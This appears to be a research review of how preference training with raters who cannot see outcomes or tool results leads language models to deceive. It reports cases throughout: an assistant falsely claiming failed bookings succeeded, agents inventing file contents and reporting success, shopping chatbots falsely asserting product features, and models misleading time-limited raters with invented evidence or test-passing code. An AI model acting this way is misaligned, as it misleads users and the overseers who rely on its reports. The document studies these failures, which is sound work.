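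Because a run's value is the sum of its rewards, the algorithm can resolve the ambiguity completely in the NumPy example. The user can't distinguish stopping after Python from a quiet success, but the algorithm can work out the value of stopping from runs that the user sees in full. It takes the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, and adds back how much worse a failed installation is than doing nothing. To a user with a trust of 0.9, a silent log looks 4.5 points better than stopping after Python, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points.

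The same reasoning doesn't solve the problem in the CUDA example. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was discarding errors. If the user thinks both cases are equally likely, their answers show only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. Each could be worth 10, or success could be worth 30 with errors discarded and −10 without. An algorithm that infers the second possibility will train the assistant to hide errors, even though it has modelled the user correctly.

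Lang and colleagues compared the two algorithms in four settings, with r = 1 throughout. They used a simulated rater and gave the algorithms the exact probability of each answer. The second algorithm also knew the rater's belief.

| Setting | Standard algorithm | Algorithm that knows B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works half the time, suspicion 0.5 | Discards errors | Discards errors | Logs errors |
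| CUDA, works one time in ten, suspicion 0.9 | Attempts openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, works half the time, trust 0.9 | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, works half the time, trust 0.1 | Long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The standard algorithm failed in all four settings, and the algorithm that knew the rater's belief succeeded in three. One of the three was a CUDA setting, where the answers don't determine the goal, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. The two NumPy results are better evidence for the method because the theory predicts success there.

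Knowing B can lead to a worse result. In the disk example, the standard algorithm assigns −2 to the message and leaves the disk alone, which loses the benefit of deleting junk but does no harm. The algorithm that knows B may delete the backups. Lang and colleagues give a similar example and suggest looking for algorithms that act cautiously when several goals fit the rater's answers.

### Getting the rater's belief slightly wrong

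Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by a small enough amount ρ, the error in the inferred returns is at most ρ times the size of the true returns times a constant that depends on B. The policy trained on those returns then can't be much worse than the best one.

The constant can be large, though. It grows quickly when B shrinks an important difference in returns almost to nothing, as happens when the rater gives little weight to one of the possibilities. In the NumPy example, the user with a trust of 0.9 scores a silent log 4.5 points above stopping. If the algorithm assumes a trust of 0.8, it values a quiet success at 4.5/0.8, or about 5.6, and still ranks it above a success with a long log, which is worth 4. The user with a trust of 0.1 scores the silent log only 0.5 points above stopping. If the algorithm assumes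 0.2, it values a quiet success at 2.5, and the assistant goes back to producing long logs. The same error of 0.1 changes the assistant's behaviour only with the suspicious user.

Seeing the agent's actions unreliably does less harm than being unable to tell them apart at all. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent takes one of two actions, worth −1 and 2, and the rater identifies the action correctly two times in three. Because the rater allows for their own mistakes, the actions appear to be worth 0 and 1. An algorithm given the rater's error rate can multiply this gap of 1 by 3 to recover the true gap, even without a record of what the rater saw each time. This correction would be impossible if the two actions always looked identical.

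### Knowing the agent instead of watching it

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the agent's policy and the dynamics exactly and reasons perfectly from them. In that case, partial observation causes no error.

In the CUDA example, a user who knows that the assistant always discards errors reads a silent log as a certain failure, worth −6. They then value the policy at ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2, which is its true value. A user who knows that the assistant always stops reads the same log as a decision to stop, and correctly values it at 0. A user who knows each policy this well could work out its average return in advance, so they wouldn't need to see the log.

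Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The rater has to know both policies and which agent produced each log, because the same silence is worth −6 from one agent and 0 from another. Someone who could calculate the average return of any policy would also have little need for an algorithm that infers it from comparisons. Still, the result shows that a rater can make up for poor observation with knowledge of the agent.

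In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove something similar for a person and an assistant who share a goal that only the person knows at first. If the person knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works, they can form accurate probabilities about what has happened, even when the assistant hides things from them. If the assistant keeps learning, the person also needs to know how its policy changes. The person doesn't need to be certain of the policy, as long as the probabilities they start with are accurate.

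Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with exactly the right goal may have to hide information. For example, it might cover the price tags on two coats to find out which one a person likes better. It doesn't need to hide information for this reason if the person can tell it what they prefer. So hiding an observation doesn't always mean the assistant has a bad goal, although in the CUDA example it made the user worse off.

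### A belief that nobody holds

One objection is that people don't assign probabilities to every possible run. If an agent issues twenty commands, and each can succeed, fail openly or fail silently, there are about 3.5 billion possible runs. A user who skims the log has an opinion about almost none of them. Lang and colleagues accept this objection, and add that beliefs differ from person to person and that people don't calculate expected returns.

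The objection weakens the proposed remedy more than the warning. The proof that training leads to deceptive inflation or overjustification doesn't use B. It needs only a score for each run, which can come from a gut reaction to the log. But an algorithm that corrects for what the rater can't see needs B or a substitute for it. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters believe about the few features of a run that matter to them, such as whether the program works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach.

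### When an agent's tools fail

Ordinary users of agents with software tools are in the same position as these raters. The agent searches, books, downloads and runs commands, and the user often sees only its account of the results. Lang and colleagues' model assumes that the rater's observation depends only on what happened, but here the agent writes much of the observation itself.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave a small, safety-trained language model a booking tool that returned an error, then trained the model on feedback from users who couldn't see the tool's response. A second language model played the users and gave a thumbs up or down instead of comparing two replies. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. Over several rounds of training, the assistant learned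 to say the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

The lie about the booking is an example of the deceptive inflation the theory predicts. Training on the feedback produced it, since the model had rarely behaved this way before. However, the simulated users were easy to fool, and each conversation lasted only two turns. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, but would probably have given a thumbs up by then.

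More capable agents do similar things even when experimenters haven't specially trained them to. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 language-model agents and found such behaviour in all of them. In one example, a download fails, and the agent writes a file with invented contents, saves it in the user's local files directory and reports success. In a customer-service case from *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an agent quotes a flight number, time and price without searching for flights. The customer later agrees to cancel a reservation, but the agent never cancels it. A rater who read only the conversation could easily miss both failures.

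The tests examined finished agents and didn't vary what raters had seen during training, so they can't establish that these agents learned to deceive from raters who couldn't see their tools. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also offers another explanation. After a tool failed, agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated that it had failed. Agents that received a clear error reported it honestly, and adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by a factor of about ten.

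On this account, much of the invention comes from agents that can't see what happened either, whereas Lang and colleagues assume an agent that sees everything. The explanation doesn't cover the booking assistant, which did receive an error and learned to conceal it. To separate the two causes, researchers could train two copies of one agent, the first with raters who see the tool responses and the second with raters who don't, then test both on failures that the tools report clearly. If the raters' limited view causes the concealment, the second copy should conceal more of these failures.

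How reliably a judge can catch these failures also depends on what it sees. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two language models judged agents' runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.58 when they sorted the agents' behaviour into types and 0.91 when they checked the agents' answers against the correct ones. A monitor that checked agents' work against the tools' actual outputs, and told the agents what to correct, reduced the number of invented answers by giving the overseer a better view, as the white lines did in the robot hand's scene.

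## What do language models learn from raters who cannot check the answer or its consequences?

Language models learn to give answers that these raters believe and like, and in some experiments the answers became less truthful as the ratings rose. A shopper who asks a chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution can't tell from reading the reply whether it is true, and finds out only after buying the television.

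### Before and after the purchase

*RLHS* distinguishes *foresight* feedback, which a rater gives at the end of a conversation, from *hindsight* feedback, which a rater gives after seeing what came of the advice. Let m be the user's state of mind after the conversation, including what they now believe, and let s be the actual state of the world, such as the resolution of each television. EU(s, m) is the expected return for a user who acts on the advice when the world is in state s. Then

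foresight value = the sum, over possible states s, of b(s | m) × EU(s, m)

hindsight value = the sum, over possible states s, of w(s) × EU(s, m)

Here b(s | m) is the probability the user gives to state s, and w(s) is the probability from a *world model*, a simulator that predicts outcomes.

Both formulas contain EU(s, m), because the user acts on the advice either way. But in the foresight value, m also determines the user's forecast, and the chatbot's answer influences m. So the chatbot can raise its rating just by making the user more hopeful. If developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot's words can't change w. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem doesn't apply to foresight feedback, because it requires the rater's beliefs to stay fixed, and here each answer can change them.

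The researchers score a shopping trip by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the shopper's requirement scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If a shopper insists on 8K and none of the three televisions in the shop has it, the best possible score is 0, for buying nothing.

| Chatbot's answer | Shopper's action | Utility the shopper expects | True utility |
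|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

Under the standard rule, a rater who compares the two conversations before the delivery prefers the false answer with probability 0.73, which falls to 0.27 if the rater compares them after the delivery.

In one of the paper's examples, two televisions have 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the chatbot's records don't give the resolution of a third, at $1,010. A chatbot trained on foresight feedback told the shopper that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the shopper bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 set. If the third set lacks 8K, buying the $1,438 set scores 1 and buying the $1,860 set scores 0.77. Under this scoring, buying the $1,010 set would be worth the risk only if the chance that it had 8K was at least 87 percent.

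### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot had a table with the price and eight features of three options, and the user had to ask about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user. It talked to two chatbots, made its choices, and judged which chatbot had served it better. The training data had 10,000 of these comparisons for each of the three tasks.

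In some runs, the simulated user gave its answer straight after the conversations. In others, it first received either *partial hindsight*, such as whether the product it had bought met its requirement, or *full hindsight*, which was all the information about the outcome. The researchers trained the chatbot with either PPO, which uses a reward network, as is usual, or DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

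| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Foresight | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With foresight feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. Since no trip scores less than −1, an average utility of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable, which was worse than buying nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new answers during training, which gives it more chances to find ones that the reward network overrates.

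Partial hindsight made using the chatbot slightly better than buying nothing, and full hindsight aligned satisfaction with utility. But with partial hindsight, a shopper who leaves because the chatbot wrongly said that nothing was suitable never learns of the mistake. In the restaurant and course tasks, foresight feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

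To test what the shopping chatbots had learned to say, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took the cheapest product in each scenario and varied what the chatbot's table showed about the feature the shopper wanted. Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9 percent of cases where the table had no information about it, and in 11.8 percent of cases where the table listed it as absent. After training on foresight feedback, it did so in 84.5 and 67.9 percent of cases, respectively. This looks like the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues predicted.

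Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and used the probabilities of its answers to measure its beliefs. They conclude that training had weakened the connection between the model's beliefs and its claims without making the model much more confused about the features.

The effects also spread beyond shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot invented content, and guessing scores about 0.5. On its question-answering part, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before the shopping training, 0.50 after training on foresight feedback, and 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback. For summaries, the scores were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.60. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, the average changed little after training on foresight feedback, from 0.44 to 0.43, but rose to 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

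### Two hundred people try the chatbots

Real people took part only after training, when the researchers recruited 200 participants online and gave each one a shopping task with a requirement such as 8K resolution. For each of the ten tasks, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on foresight feedback and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, and then chose whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers also decided whether to keep the product.

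| | Chatbot trained on foresight | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Participants chose from a few fixed questions, received replies that the researchers had generated beforehand, and couldn't look up a product's specifications. The study therefore shows what happens when people can't check a chatbot's claims, though real shoppers often can.

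Because simulated raters supplied all the training comparisons, the researchers also tested whether people would have given the same answers. They asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios. The majority agreed with the simulated rater every time, and the simulated user's purchases matched people's in 95 percent of cases. But with so few scenarios, ten matches in a row would happen about one time in twenty even if the true rate of agreement were 74 percent. A majority vote also leaves out the people who disagreed, including any who saw through the chatbot.

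### Three minutes to check a story

An earlier experiment tested people who had some means of checking answers but little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was right, and could consult the story and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

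These raters judged the models' work before and after training but didn't supply the training feedback. For the story questions, the researchers used two reward networks, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot comparisons. For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

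| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward fitted to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. When the reward was fitted to the task, raters did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since raters used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before. The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed every test the raters thought of. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness,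 and these models misled raters far less often when their answers were wrong.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. During training, the software cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average story length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model could rarely have worked out the right answer. The reward networks were given no story at all, so they couldn't have recognised a right answer.

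Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward experiment with the full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore also depended on another difference between the experiments, possibly the older model. They did not repeat the human study or the experiment with the task-specific reward.

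In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that many training systems shorten texts, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward network. They argue that real raters don't have time to check a long document. This argument supports a narrower finding, that a judge with no access to the facts rewards persuasion. A hurried rater who has the story can still catch some false claims, and a rater's ignorance doesn't justify hiding the story from the model.

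The programming result is better evidence, although the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The two-test reward agreed with raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.63), so it was a reasonable stand-in for people who test a program only briefly.

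Evidence from newer models is suggestive but doesn't settle the cause. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve versions of open models on 900 questions. Some versions were from before the training that turns models into assistants, and some were from after it. That training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the assistants than in the base models. An automatic judge that scored only surface features of the citations rated the assistants' answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they cited more.

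Raters who count references without looking them up would produce this pattern. But Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest where inventing a citation was most tempting, and it wasn't. The assistants may instead have been following the instruction to cite something. Researchers could tell which explanation is right only by varying the reward during training.

### Can a wrong simulator mislead the chatbot?

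Simulated hindsight depends on the simulator's accuracy. *RLHS* argues that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. It tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. True utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. But outcomes in the shop depend on a product's listed features, so even a weak simulator has few chances to make serious errors.

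The reply is correct about persuasion, but the chatbot can still benefit from the simulator's errors by choosing what to recommend. An answer leads the user to an action, and the simulator values the action:

score of an answer = the sum, over actions, of P(action | answer) × (true utility of the action + simulator's error)

The chatbot's wording can't change the simulator's error for a given action, but training favours answers that lead to high-scoring actions, and high scores are often partly due to errors in the action's favour. Suppose ten products are equally good and the simulator's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The product with the highest score will look about 0.46 better than it is, on average. If the products differ in quality, the chatbot may learn to recommend a worse one every time, without saying anything false about it.

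This has happened in a harder task. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built. Testing every proposal would have cost more than $16 million, so a second language model predicted the gains from a set of past results. As training went on, the first model proposed more changes that the predictor overrated, and with a fixed set of results the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random. When Lin and colleagues regularly tested some of the top-rated proposals and added the real outcomes to the predictor's records, its rankings stayed mostly reliable. The comparison isn't exact, because the predictor read the proposals and their wording may have influenced it. But nobody updated the predictor in the version that failed, so a fixed simulator is not enough to prevent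 the problem.

Simulators are especially unreliable at predicting failures that are absent from their training data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators built from recordings of a robot that never fell. They predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of 512 imagined runs, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 runs under realistic physics. A language model used as a simulator can make a cruder mistake. In a text game from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), the simulator displayed a message that the player couldn't dance but awarded ten points for dancing, which led the player to try singing next.

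*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model *exploitable* if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that if the set of possible policies is large enough, this is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equal. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a number of steps within which a simulator can avoid a relaxed form of the problem.

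Developers also need to train the simulator on actual outcomes, even if they train the chatbot on comparisons. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) starts with a language model that accurately predicts whether a push will be hazardous. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability to outcomes that never occur. Training on actual outcomes kept this at or below 1.4 points.

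If the chatbot and the simulator make the same factual error, hindsight simulation can't correct it. Suppose both are the same language model, and it treats a useless remedy as effective. The chatbot recommends the remedy, the simulated patient recovers, and the rater approves. Hindsight simulation reduces the reward for deceiving people about an outcome only when the simulator predicts that outcome correctly.

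### Consequences that arrive too late

A shopper can judge a television on the day it arrives, but other advice takes longer to prove good or bad. The theory behind *RLHS* limits how much a rater misses by stopping after N steps. If the rewards for a step can differ by at most 1, later events can change the difference between two returns by no more than

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. So it takes several hundred steps for the rater's answers to approach those of someone who sees everything, and it would take more with a higher discount factor.

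Real users can provide some hindsight without a simulator. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses their next messages. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the method shows the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each word in its original reply. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, and training discourages them. This works for faults that users notice during the conversation, but a shopper who is wrongly told that a television has 8K may not discover the error until later.

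People also take chatbots' advice when the results may not appear for months or years. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers artificial companions, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The study can't fully rule out other causes, and nearly two thirds of the users had dropped out. A simulator could take only seconds to describe a user's life a year from now, but to show a rater an effect like this one, it would have to predict what researchers took a year to measure.

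## Do experts give better comparisons than novices?

Experts can be far more accurate than novices, mainly when they know a fact that exposes a mistake. But job titles and years of experience are poor guides to who knows such facts, and experts do less well when predicting outcomes. Accurate raters are also hard to identify from their answers alone, because the answers show only who agrees with whom.

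### Accuracy, agreement and standards

Suppose doctors and laypeople compare two replies to someone who takes a blood thinner and wants to add ibuprofen. One reply says, warmly and simply, that this is fine. The other says bluntly that the combination can cause bleeding. Doctors should judge more accurately here, picking the second reply more often because they know the first is dangerous. They may also agree with each other more because they have learned the same things. But doctors and laypeople may also have different standards, so if both replies were correct, a doctor might prefer the more complete one while a layperson might prefer the one in plainer words, and neither would be mistaken.

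Each of these can make the two groups answer differently, so a difference between the groups doesn't show which of them is right. Agreement within a group doesn't show that the group is right either, since the raters with the misprinted map agreed with each other. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns against treating agreement as an absolute measure of quality.

Agreement also depends on the question. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked experts and crowd workers to judge 200 conversations in which one person supported another. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' median kappa was 0.58, higher than the crowd workers'. The experts' kappa was 0.69 on whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice, which is visible in the text, but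 only 0.29 on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings.

Comparisons remove differences in how generously raters score. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in bowel disease gave answers about it an average of 4.32 out of 5, while other clinicians gave 3.95. A rater who adds the same amount to every score still prefers the same reply. A preference for detail over plain words does change comparisons, and whether that is a problem depends on why developers use raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developers' judgement, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters whose views have authority in themselves, for example because they represent the public. Expertise is a good reason to choose a rater who provides evidence. If raters are meant to represent the public, replacing their preferences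 with a doctor's would make the data worse.

### Two experts and two crowd workers

MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons of replies from six language models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. Miranda and colleagues assumed that raters within a group don't vary. Jha (2026) tested this assumption in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1 percent of the time.

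When a group's two raters disagree, the group's label depends on how the researcher resolves the split. Jha's main analysis avoids this by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the raters within each group agreed. The experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these. In most of those cases, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie, but they picked opposite winners on about 265 comparisons (9.2 percent of the 2,885).

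Raters tend to agree when one reply is plainly better, so this sample leaves out many of the hard cases, where a lack of knowledge would presumably matter most. Jha therefore treats 9.2 percent as a floor. Including the other comparisons requires a rule for splits, and the result depends heavily on that rule. If every split counts as a tie, the same 265 comparisons have opposite verdicts, but they make up only 2.5 percent of the dataset. If splits are turned into wins where possible, opposite verdicts make up 29.8 percent.

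Even the 9.2 percent may have little to do with expertise. Suppose all four raters are equally knowledgeable, and each picks the better reply 80 percent of the time. A pair will agree on the better reply 64 percent of the time and on the worse one 4 percent of the time. When a pair agrees, it is wrong about one time in 17, so two unanimous pairs will name opposite winners about 11 percent of the time. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would probably lower that figure, but chance could still account for much of what Jha found. A simple check is to regroup each item's raters into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker. If unanimous mixed pairs also named opposite winners about 9 percent of the time, expertise would explain very little.

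A second dataset in Jha's paper gives some reason to expect that result. MT-Bench is a set of questions for comparing chatbots, and its creators and recruited experts judged some of the same replies. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. Both groups were knowledgeable, yet they did so about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers.

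### The same ranking from different labels

Jha also ranked MultiPref's six models by how often their replies won, and the experts' labels gave the same order as the crowd's. This can happen even when the two groups disagree on individual comparisons, because a win rate is an average and changes in opposite directions cancel. If experts reverse ten of the crowd's verdicts in a model's favour and ten against it, its win rate stays the same.

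It was also somewhat lucky that the ranking stayed the same. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and 2.8 percentage points. Two neighbours in the ranking were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha puts the chance that they would swap places at 38 percent. The chance of at least one change in the ranking was 28 percent. With ten models spread over the same range, it would be 86 percent.

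A reward network is more sensitive to the choice of raters than a ranking is, because it learns which features of a reply make it win. Suppose crowd workers prefer confident false statements to hesitant true ones, while experts prefer the reverse. If all six models make confident false statements equally often, both groups may rank the models the same way. But a network trained on the crowd's labels will reward confident false statements. Jha expects the choice of raters to affect reward training for a similar reason, but hasn't tested this.

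### AI judges lean towards the crowd

Developers often use a language model as a judge instead of human raters, and check it by measuring how often it agrees with people. Jha had three open models judge a sample of MultiPref. On comparisons where a model gave the same verdict after the two replies were swapped, all three agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Across all comparisons, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three could be due to chance.

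The cause of the lean is unknown. The judge with the largest lean was also the least consistent, changing its verdict in 45 percent of cases when the replies swapped places, compared with about 24 percent for the other two. Jha had first suspected that random noise in the judges' answers was hiding part of the lean, but in that case the more consistent judges should have leaned more. Another possibility is that the models learned the crowd's tastes from training data that crowd workers had produced. Jha couldn't test this without knowing where the training data came from.

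In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, GPT-4's judgements of medical summaries matched those of people without medical training 64 percent of the time and those of medical experts 51 percent of the time, though the margins of error overlap. The researchers left out the longest documents because the nonexperts had trouble finding factual errors in them.

But AI judges sometimes agree with experts. In the study of supportive conversations, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt with worked examples. Its answers matched the experts' median answers with a typical kappa of 0.60, about as closely as the experts matched each other, and it was more reliable than the crowd workers. It may have helped that Gemini answered narrow questions, such as whether the supporter had encouraged the other person to say more, whereas Jha's judges had to say which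 reply was better overall.

### Tasks with a right answer

Researchers can tell whether experts or novices are right only on tasks whose answers they already know. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to sort 60 articles, half of them written by a language model. Four people who rarely used such models, or never used them for writing, did no better than guessing: they recognised 57 percent of the AI-written articles but also mislabelled 52 percent of the human-written ones. Five people who often used the models for writing recognised 93 percent and mislabelled about 4 percent. Over 300 articles, including some that the researchers had disguised, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once.

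The gap is so large partly because of how the researchers found their experts. After one person in the first group of five did almost perfectly, the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. None of these five experts had special training in detection. The novices didn't realise how badly they were doing, and rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experts.

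Programming experience made much less difference in an experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition the function's output must satisfy. Participants correctly identified 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones. For one function, 92 percent identified the correct assertion, but 10 percent identified the incorrect one, which failed when a list contained duplicates.

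Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that years of experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions predicted accuracy. Everyone in the study could already program, so programming knowledge may still matter, but the result suggests that knowing more adds little if the rater doesn't check carefully. People who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97. When ten other programmers talked through their reasoning, they were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition.

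Self-reported expertise can be an even weaker sign of skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5 percent, and those who didn't scored 69.0 percent. Local students with expertise in English scored 80.8 percent, although it was their second language. The researchers suspect that the recruitment website hadn't made clear what it meant by expertise. The students may also have taken more care. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), people with professional training in assessing language did worse than the researchers had expected at judging essays and reading comprehension.

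In medicine, expertise can matter for finding errors without changing comparisons. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators judged 70 pairs of answers to medication questions, each with one answer from a physician and one from a chatbot.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found errors in physicians' answers | Found errors in chatbot's answers |
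|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The evaluators often disagreed about which answers contained errors, but almost never about which answer was better. The physicians' answers were so much better that a rater who missed half the chatbot's errors could still choose correctly. Expertise should matter more when two replies are close in quality and one contains a single hidden mistake, which is increasingly common as chatbots improve. The study had no independent list of errors, so some of the extra errors the expert reported may reflect stricter standards rather than better knowledge.

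Laypeople can judge medical advice reasonably well too. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people read chatbot advice that the researchers knew to be accurate or inaccurate. Depending on the case, between 62 and 87 percent thought the accurate advice was accurate. For an inaccurate answer about chest pain, 27 percent thought it was accurate and another 31 percent had no opinion. No experts took part, so the study can't show how many of those mistakes a doctor would have avoided.

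### What the experts knew

An expert might know more facts, foresee consequences better, or know what better options were available. The evidence is strongest for knowing more facts. The experts in AI-written text knew which words language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The novices treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, when the reverse is true.

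This kind of knowledge can go out of date. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts recognised 93 percent of the GPT-4o articles that the model had paraphrased to disguise them. The same expert recognised only 17 percent of articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when the researchers had o1-pro make its writing seem more human. This expert relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. The other four still did well. An agent in training also changes, so a rater who has learned its habits may have to relearn them.

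*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) also links accuracy to familiarity. Participants couldn't distinguish AI-written news from human-written news on average, but those who said they knew more about fake news did better (a correlation of 0.35). Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements and declined after about 30, apparently because of fatigue.

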